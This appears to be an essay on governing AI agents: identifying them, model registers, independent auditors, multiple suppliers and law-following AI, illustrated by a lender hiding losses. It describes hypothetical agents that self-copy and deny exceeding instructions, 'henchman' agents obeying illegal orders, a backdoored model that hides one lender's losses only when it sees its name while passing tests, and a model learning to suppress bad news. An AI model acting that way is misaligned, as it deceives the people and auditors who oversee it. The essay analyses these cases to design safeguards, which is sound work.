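After an AI agent breaks the law, investigators have to identify it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a household whose AI assistant creates 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny exceeding their instructions.

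Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each act to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent, or group of agents, with stable goals, so that punishment affects whatever did the harm. They think thin identity isn't enough because people won't always be able to control their agents, and punishing people wouldn't deter anyone if they couldn't have prevented the harm.

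Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like the company proposed in Delaware, it has human owners and an AI manager. An agent can act in its name only by presenting a digital certificate, so every contract can be traced to the owners. The manager can give other agents limited certificates, perhaps with a spending cap. Since agents need money and computing power, the manager has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. An A-corp whose manager chooses badly will lose its assets and eventually fail. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

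If they are right, punishment could work better on AI agents than Kolt expects. But their argument relies on competition and on assets that an A-corp can lose. A fine has little effect on a lender that is already insolvent. A ministry has no competitors, and taxpayers would pay its fine. Certificates are also better at identifying who signed a contract than who broke into a network, because an agent that wants to hide would not present one. Thin identity is therefore useful in every institution, though the responsible person would be an owner in a company, an office-holder in a ministry and a registered user in a commons. Thick identity that depends on the fear of losing money suits companies best.

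Officials also need to know which model an agent runs on. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would give the government confidential details of each model's size, training data, testing and known risks. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model was on the register, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

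The power to suspend an AI model would be dangerous if everyone used the same one. Suspending that model could shut down a lender, the ministry that supervises it and the gates of a farmers' canal at the same time. Officials might leave a faulty model running because they had nothing to replace it with. The power to suspend would also need safeguards, since a government could use it against a supplier whose agents refused illegal orders.

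### Records, auditors and more than one supplier

If another body keeps the records where the agents cannot change them, the agents can't tamper with them later, but they can still write false records in the first place. An independent auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the system. For the hidden losses, the auditor would ask the borrowers' banks where last month's repayments came from. If the money came from the lender itself, the loans are not really up to date.

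Hadfield would encourage private companies to develop and supply regulatory services for AI. These companies could bring more skill and investment than a ministry has. But a lender that picks and pays its own inspector may pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. A ministry could reduce this problem by assigning inspectors at random and charging lenders a standard fee.

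Buying agents from several suppliers protects against correlated failure, but only to the extent that the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Let p be the chance that each of two models misses a false account, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always miss the same accounts. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model misses 5 percent of false accounts (p = 0.05), both miss one in 400 when their errors are independent and one in 20 when their errors are identical. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, both miss about one in 38, which is about half the rate for a single model and ten times the rate for independent errors. The ministry could measure the overlap between two suppliers' models by planting false accounts and counting how many each model misses and how many both miss.

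If models from two suppliers must both approve an account, one corrupt model can't approve a false account by itself, but if either model's approval is enough, the second supplier gives an attacker another way in. It matters most that an organisation and whoever checks it use different suppliers. The lender could run entirely on one model as long as the ministry, or at least the auditors who check the ministry, used another.

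Divided powers apply the same principle to authority. Agents that prepare accounts should not approve them, and agents that draft a fine should not decide the appeal. In a state, each branch also needs to control its own agents' instructions. A court is not independent if its agents take orders from the minister, even if those agents come from a different supplier. In tests of AI teams, reviewers did little good without the information, time and authority to object.

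### Consequences for the people in charge

Liability and capital requirements influence the people who can choose, instruct or replace the agents. As the lender's decision about the safety test showed, they give an owner reason to pay for safety only if the owner has enough to lose. Liability may also fail because people don't detect the harm or can't prove what caused it. Insurance can cover larger losses, but it improves safety only if insurers can judge the risk. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports doubts among scholars that insurance improves safety, because it does not seem to have led companies to improve their cybersecurity.

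Liability is weaker against governments, and replacing an official with an AI agent can leave a victim without a remedy even if the law stays the same. In the 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose some of his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, as revenge for a disrespectful remark. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under American civil-rights law, and the state will usually pay the damages on his behalf. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may get nothing, because the statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff did not know the note was false, and in a state with strong legal immunity the prisoner cannot sue the state.

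Legislators could fix this by letting people sue the state for what its agents do. Damages would compensate the prisoner, but taxpayers would pay them, and the official who chose the agent might not be bothered. States therefore rely more on rules that stop or reverse a decision. A court can order the prison to restore the medicine, an appeal can cancel a fine, and an election can remove the government. Each of these works only if someone knows about the decision and is free to challenge it.

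### Following the order to hide the losses

If the lender's owner ordered false accounts, law-following agents would refuse because that would be illegal. An owner who expected this might have bought AI henchmen instead, which would go ahead if they thought the scheme would work. The ministry's agents have no instruction to help the owner, but they run on the same model as the lender's agents and might overlook a trick it had devised. Agents from a second supplier or a check with the borrowers' banks would probably expose it.

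This owner's stake is already worthless, so the threat of losing money no longer deters them. If the loans recover, the owner keeps the lender, and if they get worse, the creditors bear the extra losses. A higher capital requirement would have worked earlier. If the lender had started with $100 million in capital instead of $60 million, it would have survived the $80 million of losses, and the owner would still have had $20 million to protect. Once someone discovers the fraud, though, the ministry can close the lender and a court can punish the owner.

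The case changes if the finance minister gave the order because an election was three weeks away and a failed lender would look bad. The owner is delighted and does not complain. The capital requirement gives no protection because the ministry that enforces it is ignoring the breach. Agents that only follow the law would refuse to certify accounts they knew were false, but they might agree if the minister instead told them to give the lender six months to recover, because regulators often have the legal power to wait. In the 1980s, American regulators relaxed their accounting rules and let insolvent savings institutions stay open, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

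The best protection against the minister is a body that the minister doesn't control. A national audit office that reports to the legislature could keep its own copy of the lender's records and use its own agents from another supplier. A depositor or a rival lender could ask a court to review the delay. Voters could then punish the minister if they heard about it before the election. None of this would work if the minister also controlled the agents at the audit office and the courts.

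Finally, suppose neither the lender's owner nor the minister gave the order. An engineer at the company that supplies the model secretly owns part of the lender and has trained the model to protect it. The lender's agents hide the losses, the ministry's agents approve the accounts, and the owner and the minister believe their agents. The model may have passed every test of whether it follows the law, because it misbehaves only when it sees this lender's name. Certificates would lead investigators to the lender's owner, who knew nothing about the fraud. Elections and capital requirements also put pressure on the wrong people.

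The most useful safeguards against the engineer are a loyalty audit, a different model at the ministry, and evidence that the model never handles, such as a borrower's statement that she hasn't paid anything since March. Records of who trained the model could then identify the engineer. It is also possible that nobody gave an order. The model might have learned in training that people send back reports with bad news and accept reports without it. In that case, there would be no beneficiary for a loyalty audit to find, but a second model and the borrowers' evidence could still reveal the losses.

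*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) would treat the engineer's case as a reason to redesign the whole system of checks. It describes some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. It doesn't claim that AI is a person, only that it now exercises power of its own, for example over what people know and which options they see. Treating AI as an actor makes it easier to notice that one model has influence on both sides of an inspection, but it could let the people behind the model escape attention. In this case, the engineer committed the fraud and the supplier failed to notice, so a system of checks that treated "AI" as the culprit would need a way to trace responsibility back to them.

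### Shared and specific mechanisms

The table compares the mechanisms that the three forms need. Those that act on agents and records are mostly the same, but those that act on the people in control differ much more.

| Mechanism | Firm | State | Commons | Needed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following agents | Refuse the owner's illegal orders | Refuse a minister's illegal orders, after a test before deployment | Refuse to break the law or the users' own rules | All three |
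| Loyalty audits | Owner or insurer appoints the auditor | A body outside the minister's control appoints the auditor | Users share the cost or rely on a public body | All three |
| Identification | Leads to an owner | Leads to an office-holder | Leads to a registered user | All three |
| Records the agents cannot change | Open to owners, auditors and regulators | Open to courts and the legislature | Open to every user | All three |
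| Different suppliers | For accounts and audit | For ministries, courts and the audit office | For gates and meters | All three |
| Right of appeal | To the state's courts | To courts independent of the government | To fellow users first, then to the state's courts | All three |
| Capital requirements | Give owners something to lose | Have little effect, since taxpayers pay | Rarely fit, though users can pay deposits | Firm |
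| Elections with equal votes | Not required | Let citizens remove the government | Users choose their own voting rule | State |
| Outside consent before replacing agents that refuse | Not required if the new agents pass the same tests | Stops a minister from shopping for obedient agents | A users' meeting decides | Mainly state |
| Users' own meetings and measurements | Not required | Not required | Keep users able to run the resource | Commons |

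### When owner, law and citizens disagree

A company's agents should follow the owner's instructions, given through the board, unless doing so would break the law. Suppose the owner of a lending company wants to charge 30 percent interest on a risky loan. The law allows up to 36 percent, but polls show that most citizens want a limit of 20 percent. The agents should charge 30 percent. Citizens who object can ask the legislature for a lower limit, and if it passes one, the agents should obey it.

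The lender's agents follow its owner even against public opinion, but a minister has no similar right to have things done a particular way just because the minister wants it. Suppose a new minister promised voters a 20 percent limit and now orders the ministry's agents to fine any lender that charges more, before the legislature has changed the law. The agents should refuse even though most citizens approve of the order, because citizens make binding rules through the legislature.

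The agents' proper response is less clear if the minister claims that existing law allows the fines. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. If AI agents accepted every such interpretation, a president could make an illegal order look legal by adding a memo. If they rejected interpretations freely, a private company's model would be overruling an elected president on constitutional questions. As a compromise, agents could follow the official interpretation unless it conflicts with a court ruling or is clearly untenable, and send serious disputes to a court at once.

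O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule. This would link the agents' decisions to human judges, but some questions about government power never reach a court. The prediction would also have to leave out some facts, so that an agent doesn't conclude that an order is legal because it expects to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or get a pardon.

Refusing an order has different effects in a company and a state. If the lender's agents refuse to issue a loan because it might be illegal, the borrower can try another lender, and the owner loses some business. If the ministry's agents stop paying pensions because a statute is unclear, pensioners can't get the money elsewhere. Agents in government therefore need a rule for uncertain cases, such as continuing existing payments until a court decides.

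The power to replace the agents matters just as much. The lender's owner can switch to a more obliging supplier, as long as the new agents also follow the law. If a minister could replace agents whenever they refused an order, refusing would only delay it. A state could require a court or legislative committee to approve replacing agents that had refused an order as illegal. That would make it harder to remove agents that were simply wrong, so the court or committee would have to decide quickly.

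In a commons, a farmer may tell her AI delegate to report less water than she took. The delegate works for her, but it should follow the rule that all the farmers adopted over her instruction. If the farmers vote to take more than their permit allows, state law prevails over their vote. Nobody owns the canal the way shareholders own a lender, so the agent that opens the gates should take instructions from the users' meeting, not from the largest farm or the supplier.

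### Would law-following AI entrench bad law?

People have sometimes protected one another from unjust laws by not enforcing them. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it let the officials order bystanders to help. Some juries refused to convict people who had helped fugitives escape. AI agents that obeyed the statute would have caught more people than reluctant officials did.

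Law-following AI could also help whoever controls the legislature. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Agents that obeyed every properly enacted law would have carried out any law the cabinet made.

Scholars at the 2025 workshop raised less extreme versions of this worry. If agents always complied with the law, enforcement would be nearly perfect, and people would lose the leniency they are used to. Privacy rules that officials rarely enforce could suddenly affect everyone, more strictly than legislators ever intended. Someone also has to decide whether agents should follow a statute's exact words or its purpose, and a model would then apply that choice in millions of cases. Some participants worried that imposing legal duties on AI agents would distract from the companies that built them.

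Defenders of a duty for AI agents to follow the law can reply that the alternative is usually worse. An AI henchman carries out both unjust laws and illegal orders if its owner or minister wants it to. Adding the duty stops it from carrying out the illegal orders and changes nothing else. This reply is convincing if the choice is between two kinds of AI agent, but it doesn't answer someone comparing AI agents with human staff, some of whom refuse orders that are legal but cruel.

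Agents could have ethical limits too, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not want law to be the only constraint. But they think the law has a better claim to override a user's wishes than values chosen by an AI company. They cite Google's attempt in 2024 to make its Gemini image generator show a wider range of people, which led it to produce pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many critics thought the pictures reflected the company's politics. In a democracy, voters can replace the legislators who write a bad law, but they have no vote on how a company trains its model. This argument is strongest while elections are free, and it is no reason to obey a government that has abolished them.

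O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes go first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, so that no one person controls how every agent interprets the law. If a single judge decided, one mistake could change the behaviour of every government agent overnight. A random panel also makes it harder to pick a friendly judge, but it cannot help much if one party has appointed nearly all the judges.

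The Enabling Act shows the limits of legal safeguards. Parliament voted while Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding and armed Nazis stood in the chamber, so there were good reasons to call the act invalid. German judges applied it anyway. An AI agent that acted on its predictions of how those judges would rule would have obeyed it too. A state seeking some protection against unjust laws could therefore keep people in the jobs where enforcing such laws would do the most harm, for example by requiring a human officer to carry out each arrest, eviction or deportation. Some officers would refuse, and the others would at least have to see what they were doing.
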